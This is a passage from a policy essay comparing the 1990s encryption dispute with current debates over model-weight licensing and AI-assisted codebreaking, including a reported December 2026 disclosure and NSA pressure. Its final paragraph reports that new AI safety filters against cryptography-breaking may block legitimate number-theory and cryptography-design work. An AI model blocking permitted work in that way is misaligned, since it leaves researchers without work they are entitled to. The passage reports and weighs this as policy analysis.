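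The most useful legal lesson may be about procedure. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still include speech protections in any licensing system. To address the Bernstein majority's concerns, such a system would need definite criteria, deadlines and court review. These safeguards would also make it harder for officials to use a rule meant to prevent misuse to favour friendly companies or protect an intelligence advantage.

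Intelligence officials expected to lose the fight over encryption eventually but wanted more years of readable messages, and they probably got some, so the history doesn't show that delay is worthless. Supporters of withholding model weights can likewise value a delay even if other developers will publish equally good models later. They still have to say what someone will do with the time and who will be worse off because of the delay.

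### Code-breaking models in December 2026

AI has since revived the dispute over cryptography. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that unreleased models had helped researchers at both companies find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate danger to the public and that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected. They had told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the leading companies to pause such work, partly because it feared China might steal it. The NSA denies trying to slow AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

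In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) warns that limits on using AI for cryptography could let the NSA stifle independent research, as it has tried to do before, "all in the name of AI safety". Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive research, limiting what commercial users can do, and giving itself privileged access to discoveries.

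The comparison is only partly right, because the NSA now urges everyone to adopt stronger encryption, whereas in the 1990s the government tried to keep exported encryption weak. There is also a better case for restricting codebreaking than for restricting encryption, because codebreaking is a form of attack. But the motives are mixed, as they were in the 1990s. If the NSA got codebreaking methods before others had replaced their old systems, it could read messages that other agencies couldn't, and a rule meant to stop criminals would protect that lead.

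Grubbs reports that Anthropic now forbids customers to use its hosted Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, including customers in its programme for verified security professionals. Anthropic expects its new filters to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but says they may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory. Grubbs expects companies as large as Google to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers go without. Those researchers could download an open model instead, if one is good enough at the mathematics, and no company could add new filters to the downloaded copy.
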